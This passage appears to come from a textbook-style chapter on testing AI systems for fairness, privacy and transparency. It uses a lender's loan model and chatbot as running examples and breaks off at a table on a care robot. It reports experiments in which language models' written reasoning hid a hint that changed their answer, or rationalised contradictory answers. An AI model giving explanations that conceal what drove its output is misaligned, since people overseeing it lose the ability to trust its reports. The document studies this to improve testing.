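The left side is the number of good loans for each bad one. If the two groups have the same error rates, TPR/FPR is the same for both. But $p/(1-p)$ is 2.33 for group A, where 70% would repay, and 1 for group B, where 50% would. So the number of good loans per bad loan must differ between the groups, and so must precision.

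Suppose the developer improves the model to a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.20 in both groups. Precision is then 0.91 in group A and 0.82 in group B. The selection rates are 0.69 and 0.55, and their ratio is still just below 0.8. The lender could instead try to raise group B's precision to 0.91 with the original model. If the model still approved 160 good borrowers in that group, it would have to cut the number of defaulters it approved from 40 to 15. Its false positive rate would then be 0.08 for group B and 0.20 for group A.

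The conflict disappears if both groups repay at the same rate. It also disappears if the model never approves a defaulter, as a perfect predictor wouldn't, because precision is then 1 in both groups. (A model that approves only defaulters also escapes, but no lender wants one.)

Chouldechova proved the result by rearranging the same relation, and used it to explain the COMPAS figures. In data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed and a high score meant roughly the same in both groups, as Northpointe had argued, the error rates had to differ too. Some critics thought the investigation by Angwin and colleagues had set the cutoff for "high-risk" too low, at 4 on a ten-point scale. Chouldechova found that a considerable imbalance in error rates remained with a cutoff of 7.

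Unequal false positive rates can directly affect defendants. Suppose a court gives everyone above the risk score cutoff a sentence two years longer than everyone below it. If the false positive rates of two groups differ by 20 percentage points, then among people who would never have reoffended, those in the group with the higher rate serve almost five months longer on average.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a parallel theorem about scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. A score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the people in each group who score 0.8 repay. They showed that, with the same two exceptions, a calibrated score can't also have the same average in both groups, both among people who repay and among people who default. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the conflict back to research on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s.

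### Ways of living with the conflict

The theorems concern exact equality, but Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners rarely need it. They think false positive rates that differ by 2%, 5% or even 10% may be satisfactory, depending on the use. When they allowed a small margin on each metric, they found large sets of models that met three criteria at once, including in experiments on five real datasets. A limit on how many people can be selected, such as a fixed number of loans, could make such models easier to find.

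The improved model has equal error rates and precisions that differ by a little under 0.10, so it passes all three criteria with a margin of 0.10 but fails with a margin of 0.05. To pass at 0.05 while keeping error rates equal and approving 90% of good borrowers, it would have to cut its false positive rate from 0.20 to about 0.09, which means approving fewer than half as many defaulters. Bell and colleagues are right that the theorems rule out less than people often suppose. But when repayment rates are as far apart as these, the lender needs either a generous margin or a much better model. A generous margin also has a drawback, because at 0.10 the original model's true positive rates would pass too, although it refuses good borrowers in group B twice as often.

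Another approach is to apply different criteria to the scores and to the decisions made with them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who require the scores to be calibrated but only the decisions to have equal error rates. They also worked out when suitable scores exist, since sometimes none do. The paper presents this as reconciling calibration with equal error rates. The approach can't also equalise the precision of the approvals, because the formula above applies to any set of yes-or-no decisions.

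The lender may not need every criterion. ICO (2023), the British data protection regulator, tells organisations to choose fairness metrics that suit the context and their objectives, and to record why they chose them. One of its examples is a loan model tested for equal true positive rates. This seems sensible if the main worry is that the lender will reject people who would have repaid. If the loans are expensive and a default can ruin someone, false positive rates deserve as much attention. Precision matters most to the lender, but also to borrowers if the lender uses it to set interest rates.

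False positive rates are a risky criterion to use alone. Even if a model estimates everyone's risk accurately and applies the same cutoff to everyone, its false positive rates will generally differ between groups whose risks are distributed differently, as *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains. A developer can equalise the rates by using a different cutoff for each group or by making worse predictions for one group. In one of the paper's examples, the rates become equal only when the risk scores for Black defendants are barely better than random. The loan model has this problem to some extent, because its false positive rates are equal but it is worse at recognising good borrowers in group B.

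Smola and Smola proved that no finite checklist of group criteria can certify a model as fair. Each criterion compares an average between the groups, such as the average approval rate, and if the groups' data differ at all, some other average always differs too. There may be no reason to care about that other average, so the result is weaker as a claim about fairness than as a claim about checklists. They also show that well-chosen criteria shrink the largest difference that could remain, so a longer checklist can still be worth having.

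Checklists often overlook people who belong to two groups at once. The ICO warns that metrics usually compare groups within a single category, such as race. A model could approve good borrowers at the same rate for men and women, and for young and old, but still refuse far more of the young women if it refused fewer older women and young men. Testers can check for this by splitting the groups further, but each group will then contain fewer people.

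### How sure the tester can be

Even the two groups in the loan test are small enough to cause trouble. The true positive rates rest on 420 people in group A and 200 in group B, and another sample of borrowers would give slightly different rates. The standard error of the 0.10 gap, which measures how much it would typically vary between samples, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{420} + \frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{200}} \approx 0.032$$

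A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gap, so it runs from about 0.04 to 0.16. (If the lender repeated the test on many samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap.)

Suppose the lender had decided beforehand to tolerate a gap of up to 0.05. The measured gap is twice as large, but the interval contains values on both sides of 0.05. The lender can be fairly confident that there is a gap, but it can't tell with confidence whether the gap is within the tolerance.

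If the rates stayed the same, testing about 1,600 people would be enough to show that the gap exceeds 0.05, because the bottom of the interval would rise just above that value. A worse problem is that hardly any model could have been shown to meet the tolerance in the original test. Even if the model had approved exactly 90% of good borrowers in both groups, the interval would still have run from about −0.05 to 0.05.

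The lender also has to decide in advance how to treat an unclear result. If a model passes unless it clearly breaches the tolerance, a lender who wants a pass has a reason to test as few people as possible. The opposite rule, which fails a model unless it clearly meets the tolerance, is safer for applicants, but almost any model will fail when tested on a small minority group, however fair it is. That rule is therefore workable only if the lender can get more data. When numbers are too small to be reliable, the EEOC's guidelines suggest using data from a longer period or from the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere.

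### Changing one detail at a time

Comparing groups means comparing different people, who may differ in many relevant ways. Paired testing avoids this by comparing an application with an altered copy of itself. The tester takes an application, changes only a protected attribute, such as sex, and runs both versions through the model. The simplest metric is the share of the $n$ pairs in which the decision changes:

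$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{Y}(x_i, \text{male}) \neq \hat{Y}(x_i, \text{female})\right]$$

where $x_i$ is everything else in application $i$, and the bracketed term counts 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they match.

If the decision changes in 30 out of 1,000 pairs, the flip rate is 3%. The tester should also check which version gets the worse decision. If it is the female version in 28 of the 30 pairs, the model is biased against women. If it is each version 15 times, the model is using an attribute it should ignore, but not consistently against either sex.

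Paired testing needs no outside test oracle, because the tester only checks that the two decisions match. It is also a narrow test of individual fairness, in which $d$ treats the two versions as identical.

If the model never receives the applicant's sex, the flip rate is zero by construction. The model may still refuse good female borrowers twice as often as good male ones, because part-time work and gaps in employment can act as proxies for sex. The tester could change the proxies as well, but then has to decide how a woman's application would look if she were a man, including whether he would have taken the career break or earned a higher salary. The answers depend on how society works, and two reasonable testers may construct different copies of the same application.

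Group metrics can miss disparities that paired testing detects. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes work by Sariola and colleagues (2026), who resampled hiring data so that the groups had equal base rates. The usual fairness measures then seemed to show parity, but the disparity measured with data from an audit study was still about 10%. In a typical audit study, researchers do paired testing on human decision-makers by sending employers matched applications that differ in a detail such as the name. Using both kinds of test is better, because a model can pass either one and fail the other.

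If the lender never asked applicants for their ethnicity, the tester can't calculate any group metric for it, and the application has no ethnicity field to change. The tester can guess ethnicity from names or addresses, but wrong guesses tend to hide the gap between groups. If the guesses are wrong for a random 20% of people, the true positive rates in the loan test become about 0.89 and 0.83, and the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.055, so the model appears to almost meet the tolerance of 0.05. The distortion may be worse with real guesses, because their errors are unlikely to be random.

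The ICO notes that using protected characteristics in fairness tests may require extra safeguards for people's rights. In the United States, the EEOC (2026) has proposed ending the reports in which employers give the demographic make-up of their workforce. Those reports aren't tests of models, but outsiders could lose a source of information. By contrast, the 1978 guidelines allow the agencies to infer an adverse impact if an employer hasn't kept records and employs unusually few people from a group.

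### Fairness tests for generative models

Now suppose the lender adds a chatbot that answers customers' questions about loans. The chatbot doesn't approve anyone, so there is no selection rate or true positive rate to calculate. It may still discourage some customers from applying, explain the options more fully to others, or describe a typical borrower in a way that insults some people. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) identifies several reasons why a system like this is harder to test for fairness. The output is open-ended, the same prompt can produce different answers, and it is often unclear how a piece of text leads to a benefit or a harm.

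Truong and colleagues concentrate on metrics that use the model's output, since testers can calculate these without access to its internal workings. They divide them into three types:

- Distribution-based metrics count how often neutral words appear with words for a group. A tester might ask for a hundred stories about a successful borrower and count the men and women.
- Classifier-based metrics change the group in a prompt, for instance from "she" to "he", and use another model to compare the answers. This is paired testing for text.
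- Lexicon-based metrics count words from a prepared list of insults, stereotypes or other harmful language, and compare the counts across groups.

All three types can easily mislead. Counting the women in the stories about borrowers doesn't show whether half the borrowers should be women or whether the share should match the lender's real customers. A word list may flag ordinary dialect as offensive and miss a polite refusal to help. A fairness test can itself be unfair if it relies on toxicity measures. Truong and colleagues cite research which found that such measures ignored differences of dialect and culture, and flagged speech from minority groups twice as often as other content.

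Paired tests also need more care with a chatbot because its answers vary. If a tester asks the same question with two different names and gets different answers, the cause may be the name or the model's randomness. The tester therefore has to repeat each prompt many times and compare rates. For example, a chatbot might encourage the customer to apply in 70% of 200 runs with one name and 64% of 200 runs with the other. The gap is 6 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −3 to 15, so there may be no underlying difference. Distinguishing a gap of this size from zero would take nearly 500 runs per name, for only one question and one pair of names.

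A different answer isn't always unfair. If a customer asks which health checks to book, a chatbot should give a man and a woman partly different advice. A paired test that treats every difference as a fault would penalise the correct answer and reward a vague one.

Existing benchmarks have had more basic faults. Truong and colleagues cite a 2021 review by Blodgett and colleagues, who found widely used benchmarks with typos, missing words, and pairs in which more than one thing had changed, so that a tester couldn't tell which change affected the answer. Some benchmarks also compared groups that weren't comparable. Other researchers found that metrics which supposedly measured the same bias gave contradictory results. Having more metrics doesn't help much. A survey that Truong and colleagues cite counted 15 metrics that use generated content alone, and a developer who can pick freely among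 them may find one that the model passes.

Truong and colleagues think that many of these problems arise because testers go straight from the word "fairness" to a metric. They want the tester to specify three things beforehand: the harm or benefit at stake, the morally arbitrary factors that should make no difference to it, and the morally decisive factors that may. Their criterion is

$$F(b \mid s, d) = F(b \mid s', d)$$

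where $F$ is the distribution of the benefit or harm $b$, $s$ and $s'$ are two values of the arbitrary factors, and $d$ stands for the decisive ones. (This $d$ has nothing to do with the distance measure in individual fairness.) In words, people who are alike in the ways that matter should have the same prospects, whatever their group.

Equal true positive rates are a special case in which the benefit is a loan, the arbitrary factor is the group, and the decisive factor is whether the applicant would repay. For the chatbot, the lender might define the benefit as accurate information about every loan the customer qualifies for, treating the customer's name and dialect as arbitrary and income and existing debts as decisive. A tester could then write pairs of questions with the same finances but different names or dialects, and count how many suitable loans each answer leaves out. This is a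 much better test than counting insults, because a customer who never hears about the cheapest loan may lose money even if the chatbot is polite.

The method doesn't determine which factors are decisive, and Truong and colleagues don't claim that it settles disagreements about them. Someone could argue that existing debts shouldn't count against a customer who borrowed to pay for medical treatment. If the lender accepts that argument, it has to change the pairs and run the test again, and a chatbot that passed the first time may fail.

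## Testing for privacy and for transparency

Suppose the lender trained its chatbot on old conversations in which some customers mentioned illnesses, divorces or unpaid debts. To test privacy, a tester checks whether the chatbot could reveal these details to other people. Testing for transparency includes checking whether a customer can find out why the chatbot advised her not to apply.

Privacy and transparency need very different tests. Part of privacy has a mathematical definition precise enough that a tester can sometimes prove a developer's claim false. Transparency has no comparable definition, because it depends on who needs to understand what.

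### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the result of a computation. If a chatbot would have turned out almost the same without training on a customer's conversation, it can't reveal much about what that customer said.

Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of training data that differ by a single record, and let $M$ be the training procedure. $M$ involves chance, so it can produce different models from the same data. In the standard definition, which Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, also use, $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set $A$ of possible results,

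$$P(M(D) \in A) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in A) + \delta$$

The parameter $\varepsilon$ limits how much more likely one record can make any result. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ a result can be at most about 1.1 times as likely with the record as without it. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the limit is about 2.7 times, and at $\varepsilon = 8$ it is nearly 3,000 times. The parameter $\delta$ is a small allowance for results that exceed the limit, and developers usually set it below one divided by the number of records. Smaller values of both parameters give stronger privacy.

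Developers get this guarantee by adding noise. A neural network learns through many small adjustments, each calculated from a batch of training examples. The usual private method, DP-SGD, first limits each example's influence by scaling down ("clipping") any contribution that exceeds a fixed size. It then adds random noise to the total to hide the influence that remains.

A claimed $\varepsilon$ means little until the developer says what counts as one record. Google's language model VaultGemma has a guarantee of $\varepsilon \le 2$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). *VaultGemma* (2025) acknowledges that if the same sequence occurs twice in the training data, the guarantee treats the copies as separate records. Likewise, if a lender protected each conversation separately, a customer with forty conversations would have a much weaker guarantee than a customer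 with one.

### Auditing a privacy claim

A tester can measure leakage with membership inference, which tries to work out from a model whether a particular record was in its training data. If the model was trained on the records of customers in debt counselling, membership alone reveals that someone had trouble with debt. Membership inference is also a sensible minimum to test because an attacker who can't even tell whether a record was present can't extract the whole record, as Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Debugging Differential Privacy*.

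A simple attack uses the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a record. Models tend to predict their training data better than other data, so the attacker answers "member" whenever the loss is below a cutoff. The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the attacker answers "member" when the record was in the training data, and the false positive rate (FPR) is how often the attacker does so when it wasn't.

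These two rates are enough to test a claimed $\varepsilon$. Let $D$ contain the record and $D'$ lack it, and let $A$ be all the models for which the attack answers "member". Then $P(M(D) \in A)$ is the true positive rate and $P(M(D') \in A)$ is the false positive rate, so the definition becomes

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$$

Subtracting $\delta$, dividing by FPR and taking logarithms gives the audit bound:

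$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

If an attack on the lender's training procedure has a true positive rate of 0.12 and a false positive rate of 0.01, and $\delta$ is negligible, then $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln 12$, or about 2.5. A claim by the lender that $\varepsilon = 1$ would be false, because $\varepsilon = 1$ limits the true positive rate to about 0.027 at that false positive rate.

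If the lender had claimed $\varepsilon = 8$, the audit would neither refute nor confirm the claim. The true value could be 2.5, 8 or 50, since a better attack might have found more leakage. With this formula, no attack with a false positive rate of 0.01 could refute a claim of 8, because even one that identified every member would give a lower bound of only $\ln 100$, or about 4.6.

The definition also holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped, so the tester can calculate a second bound from the attack's "non-member" answers:

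$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{(1 - \text{FPR}) - \delta}{1 - \text{TPR}}$$

In the example this gives only about 0.12, but it would exceed 8 if the attack missed fewer than about one member in 3,000. So to refute large values, the tester needs an attack that almost never gives a false alarm or almost never misses a member, and very many trials to show this.

Real attacks reach rates like those in the example. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) describes an attack on the language model Llama 3.1 8B that, using a set of clinical notes, had a true positive rate of 12.42% at a false positive rate of 1%.

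### How many trials an audit needs

The bound applies to the true rates, but the tester can only estimate them. In an extreme example from Tramèr and colleagues, an attack identifies one member and raises no false alarms. The formula then divides by zero and $\varepsilon$ appears infinite, though the attack may have succeeded by luck.

Auditors therefore replace the measured true positive rate with the lowest statistically plausible value, and the measured false positive rate with the highest. Suppose the lender's tester trains 1,000 models with the record and 1,000 without it, and the attack classifies the record as a member for 120 of the first group and 10 of the second. With 95% confidence, the true positive rate is at least 0.100 and the false positive rate is at most 0.018, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 1.7, rather than the 2.5 calculated from the measured rates. This still refutes a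 claim that $\varepsilon$ is 1. With 100 models of each kind and the same measured rates, the bound would fall to about 0.15, and the tester would have shown almost nothing. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) states the general rule that an audit refutes a claim only if the lower bound at the chosen confidence level exceeds the claimed value.

Tramèr and colleagues used this method to find an error in another team's published code. The code implemented a training method that reached 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits and supposedly guaranteed $\varepsilon = 0.21$. The auditors trained 100,000 models on the standard dataset and 100,000 on the same data plus one mislabelled image. Their attack classified the image as part of the training data for 4,922 of the models trained with it and 174 of the others. After allowing for chance, they concluded with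 near certainty that $\varepsilon$ was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value. The guarantee failed because the code mistakenly divided the noise by the batch size. Training 1,000 models would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence, and would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor.

Such errors are common. Cebere and colleagues audited 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations. Their tool runs a program on two datasets that differ by one record, keeps the randomness the same, and checks for changes that shouldn't occur. This is verification, since it checks the code against the mathematics. It also shows the developer where the fault is, which an attack on the finished model does not.

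How much leakage an audit finds depends on the attack as well as the system. *Canaries in the Bank* (Aketi, Ullah and Gade, 2026) audited a method for generating synthetic text from users' private data, with a theoretical limit of $\varepsilon = 1.695$. When the target was a real user's text, the best attack showed only that $\varepsilon$ was at least 0.68. The figure rose to 1.11 when the target was a made-up user whose records were random strings. The lower figure offers ordinary users some reassurance, but it would be a mistake to publish it as the system's $\varepsilon$.

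### Do language models repeat their training data?

Most language models have no differential privacy guarantee, so testers check directly whether they leak training data. In a common test of memorisation, testers take 100 tokens from a training document, give the model the first 50 and check whether it produces the other 50. Google ran this test on VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, using about a million samples. It found no memorisation in VaultGemma but found some in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy.

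The measured memorisation rate depends on how closely a model's output must match the original text. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google also counted continuations that differed slightly from the original, which raised the rate roughly 24-fold on average. Its tools found no personal information in the memorised outputs, but there could have been some below their detection threshold.

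A model can also produce a training text without having memorised it, because some phrases are easy to guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, deal with this by running the same test on similar texts that the model can't have seen, such as Wikipedia articles written after its training. If $N$ unseen texts serve as controls, the tester calculates

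$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high as the tested text}}{N + 1}$$

where the score measures how readily the model produces the text. With 999 controls, four of which score at least as high, $p$ is 0.005, so the tester can reasonably conclude that the model memorised the text. A large $p$ doesn't show that the model has forgotten it, because another prompt might still bring it out.

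The controls matter a lot for short passages. The model OLMo 2 32B correctly completed the last 10 tokens of 7.5% of Wikipedia passages from its training data. It did the same for about 1.8% of passages outside its training data, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was guesswork.

These tests show what someone can get out of a model by trying. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) studied how much training data models reveal when nobody is trying to extract it. They prompted three open models with everyday sentences and, for comparison, with the openings of training documents. The models copied much less after everyday sentences, with the longest match to the training data averaging 13 to 18 tokens instead of 25 to 32. With no prompt at all, they copied at least as much as they did after document openings in three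 of four comparisons, but most of this was licences, code and templates. These results are reassuring for most people, but they don't rule out the leak of a particular customer's messages.

Commercial safeguards don't reliably prevent deliberate extraction of training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered long passages of books from three of four commercial models and part of a first chapter from the fourth. In a few cases they recovered almost a whole book, but most attempts produced 10% of a book or less. The models date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. Books that many websites quote are also easier for a model to memorise than one customer's conversation.

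Membership inference attacks on language models have had mixed results. Researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing. *CheckMIABench* (2026) tested several attacks on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and found none that was significantly better than guessing. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used a stronger attack, training over 4,000 models for comparison. It did clearly better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. For one small model, training twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. This matters to the lender because a firm with only a few thousand conversations will probably train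 on each of them several times.

A good result on one leakage test is weak evidence that a system would do well on the others. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could detect that a text was in the training data and how easily they could extract it. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites research showing that word-for-word memorisation doesn't necessarily predict what someone can find out by asking ordinary questions. A chatbot might never repeat a customer's message but still correctly answer "Does Anna Keller have debts?" The lender should test ordinary questions too, since most people would look for information that way.

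### What leakage tests leave out

Suppose the lender trains the chatbot with a very small $\varepsilon$ and it passes every leakage test. The customers had agreed to let the lender keep their conversations to deal with complaints, but nobody asked them about training a chatbot. Many people would call this a breach of privacy even though nothing leaked. The World Privacy Forum (2024) complains that much use of personal data happens without people's effective knowledge or consent, and an audit of the model can't detect this.

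NIST, the American standards institute, included a pyramid diagram in its 2023 draft guidance on differential privacy, with $\varepsilon$ in the smallest block, at the top. The largest block, at the bottom, represents the exposure that comes from collecting the data at all. NIST adds in a presentation that differential privacy doesn't necessarily protect the stored data if someone hacks the server.

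Differential privacy also permits inferences that don't depend on any one person's record. If the training data show that people who suddenly buy baby clothes often ask for larger loans, a lender can use a model to guess that a new customer is pregnant. The model would have learned the pattern without her record, so the guarantee holds, but she may still object to the guess.

Testing for consent, purpose and appropriate use requires documents and judgement. For consent, the tester can draw a sample of training records and look for a matching permission for each. For purpose, a reviewer can compare what the lender told customers when it collected their data with what it later did with the data. Appropriate use is the hardest to test, because the reviewer has to decide whether customers could reasonably have expected their messages to train a chatbot, and two careful reviewers may disagree.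 The lender could ask some customers what they expected, which would give the reviewer at least some evidence.

### Who needs to understand what

Like the drone's medics and investigators, the people who ask about the loan model need different information. A refused applicant wants to know what to change, while a regulator wants to know how the model treats thousands of applicants.

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, is built around this difference. It distinguishes users, the general public and bystanders, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0, for no transparency, to 5. In outline, the scale for users is:

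- Level 1: the user gets accessible information about how the system works and how it will behave in typical situations.
- Level 2: the user can learn this interactively, for example by rehearsing situations in a simulation.
- Level 3: the user can ask why the system just did something and get a short, immediate explanation.
- Level 4: the user can ask what the system would do in a given situation.
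- Level 5: the system explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to the user and the context.

A developer can use the standard to specify the levels a system needs, and an assessor can use it to find out which levels the system has reached. The lender might want level 4 for applicants, so that they can ask what would happen if they borrowed less, and a different level for investigators, but a single transparency score would not show both levels.

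The levels mainly grade what the system offers. A chatbot that immediately answers every "why?" could seem to meet level 3 even if customers misunderstand its answers or the answers are false. It is therefore better to use three separate criteria for transparency: whether the developer discloses the required information, whether the intended reader can use it, and whether an explanation matches what drove the output.

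### Disclosure

Disclosure is the easiest criterion to test. The tester lists the information a requirement calls for and marks each item as present or absent in the published documents.

Many developers publish a model card, a short document describing what a model is for, how they tested it and what its limits are. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) checked ten model cards against 43 ethical requirements drawn from guidelines and documentation frameworks. All ten cards explained the quality of the data, the process or the results. Six gave some assessment of the risks of using the model, but none explained how the developer protected the people in the data. The cards concentrated on capability and reliability and neglected explainability, fairness and users' autonomy. The sample is small, but earlier studies had singled out five of the cards as good examples, so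 ordinary cards may well be worse.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index does something similar for the companies behind large AI models. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering matters such as training data, computing power, risks and use. In the December 2025 edition the average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024, but the fall is hard to interpret because the researchers had changed the indicators and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. The low average shows that many companies leave out information that at least one competitor publishes.

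A high disclosure score isn't evidence of good conduct. A company that openly admits to training on people's messages without permission should get credit for transparency but fail on privacy.

### Whether the reader can use it

A document can meet every legal requirement and still be useless to the person who needs it. Zhou and Chen consider model cards and similar documents essential but "less actionable", because developers may learn that a model has a weakness without learning what to do about it.

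The most direct test is to give intended readers a task. The lender could show its explanation to a hundred people who resemble refused applicants, then ask which of three changes would have got the loan approved: a smaller loan, a longer repayment period or a higher income. The tester can find the correct answer by running the changed applications through the model. A second group should attempt the same task without the explanation, because some people will guess correctly. If 70% of the first group and 65% of the second choose correctly, the explanation isn't much help.

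Asking people whether an explanation was clear is a poor way to test whether it helped them judge the system's answer. Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who read language models' normal explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Kim and colleagues found something similar in a 2025 experiment with 308 people, who answered factual questions with help from a language model. People relied more on answers that came with an explanation, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. Readers can therefore like an explanation that makes them worse at catching mistakes. The lender should include some cases in which the chatbot is wrong, and count how many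 people notice.

### Whether the explanation is true

The remaining criterion is faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation identifies what drove the decision. Suppose the lender's model refuses an applicant and the explanation given is a short credit history. The tester can check this with paired testing, changing only the length of the credit history. If the score hardly moves, but changing only the applicant's employer moves it a lot, the explanation is wrong. Over many applications, the metric could be the share of explanations that cite one of the three factors with the largest effect on that applicant's score.

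Changing an application needs some care, because the result may describe an impossible person, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years of credit history. The training data included no one like that, so the model's response is weak evidence of how it treats real applicants.

Language models are harder to test because they write their own explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested these explanations by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the other cases, a reader would have seen a plausible argument for the answer and no mention of the hint.

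Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used questions without hints. They asked a model whether X was larger or earlier than Y and, separately, whether Y was larger or earlier than X. Sometimes the model answered yes both times and gave reasons for each answer, so at least one set of reasons was a rationalisation. This happened consistently for 13% of question pairs with GPT-4o mini, but for well under 1% with several stronger models.

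The two experiments can't be compared directly. Hints push a model strongly towards a particular answer, which most ordinary questions don't, and the reversed questions detect only rationalisations that lead to a contradiction. The developers have also replaced these models, so the percentages don't describe current ones. The methods are still useful, and the lender could adapt the hints by putting a foreign-sounding name in the question. If the name changes the advice but the chatbot cites only income, the explanation is false and the chatbot also has a fairness problem.

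A faithfulness test has the same weakness as a privacy audit. It can show that an explanation is unfaithful, but a pass covers only the influences the tester thought to try.

### When one principle costs another

Each of these criteria can conflict with the others, with fairness, or with how well the system does its job. The best-studied conflict comes from adding noise to protect privacy, which affects small groups most.

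The lender wants to publish how many borrowers in each town repaid their loans. Each person changes a count by at most one, so the lender can get differential privacy by adding noise with a typical size of $1/\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 10 people. Noise of this size changes the repayment rate by 0.1 percentage points in a town with 10,000 borrowers. In a village with 50 borrowers, it changes the rate by 20 points, so an 80% rate might appear as 60%.

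Something similar can happen when developers train a model with DP-SGD. Examples from a small group often differ from what the model has learned from everyone else, so they lead to larger adjustments, which clipping reduces more. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) mathematically derives this disadvantage for under-represented groups in a simple type of network. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments at $\varepsilon = 5$ in which private training widened performance gaps between groups on some datasets but not on others. Choosing settings specifically for private training didn't reliably fix this, and the search for better settings itself leaks some private information.

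Small groups may also need the protection most. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) cites studies in which under-represented groups were often more vulnerable to membership inference. If the lender removes the noise to give the small group better decisions, it may expose those same people.

The overall loss of accuracy depends a lot on $\varepsilon$. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found that medical models often remained accurate enough for clinical use at $\varepsilon$ around 10, but lost a lot of accuracy around 1. In one study of brain scans, accuracy was 90.1% without differential privacy, 90% at $\varepsilon = 10$ and 81.6% at $\varepsilon = 1$. Only a minority of the studies checked whether some groups of patients lost more accuracy than others, so an acceptable average may hide the same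 problem that the village had.

Differential privacy also lowers the performance of language models. VaultGemma, which was trained with it, scored 11% on a general knowledge test, while a similar-sized Gemma model trained without it scored 40%. VaultGemma performs about as well as non-private models did five years earlier.

Private models know less, and Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that they fill the gaps with false statements. The team trained a model on Wikipedia articles about recent AI topics and asked it to write about the same topics. Without differential privacy, 37.7% of its claims were correct. At $\varepsilon = 8$, 31.6% were correct, no better than the 32.9% before training on the articles. For the lender, this could mean a chatbot that protects its customers' secrets but invents the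 terms of a rarely used loan. The lender should therefore run its privacy, fairness and accuracy tests on the same version of the chatbot, with the same $\varepsilon$. Otherwise it could report the privacy of one version and the accuracy of another, even though no customer would get both.

Transparency can also reduce privacy. A good way to explain a loan refusal is to show the applicant a similar person whom the model approved, but if that person is a real customer, the explanation reveals her income and debts. The lender could invent a similar person instead, as long as it checks that the model would approve her.

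## Validating systems that make ethical decisions by rules

The loan model predicts who will repay, so a tester can measure how well it predicts and then ask separately whether it is fair. These two questions are harder to separate when a system makes ethical choices. For example, a care robot may have to decide whether to respect a patient's refusal to take her medicine or try to change her mind. The robot does this well only if it chooses ethically, so functional and ethical validation partly overlap.

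Ethical and functional validation remain partly separate. The robot also has to fetch the right pills and notice that the patient has refused them, and a tester can check both without any ethical theory. Even a robot that always made the right choice could violate the patient's privacy, for example by sending health records to its manufacturer.

Some developers write the ethical part of an AI system as explicit rules. This makes testing easier because testers can read the rules as well as watch what the robot does.

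### The care robot and its six rules

In *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, Dyoub and Lisi (2025) work through the care robot's dilemma. The patient is a competent adult, and the robot can accept her refusal, try again later or try again now. It chooses based on the risk of physical harm to her, which it estimates from her mental condition and the severity of her illness, each rated from 0 to 10.

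The rules use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A severity of 6, for instance, might make "severity is medium" true to degree 0.7 and "severity is high" true to degree 0.3. The two inputs determine the risk as follows:

| | Mental condition good | Mental condition average | Mental condition bad |
|---|---|---|---|
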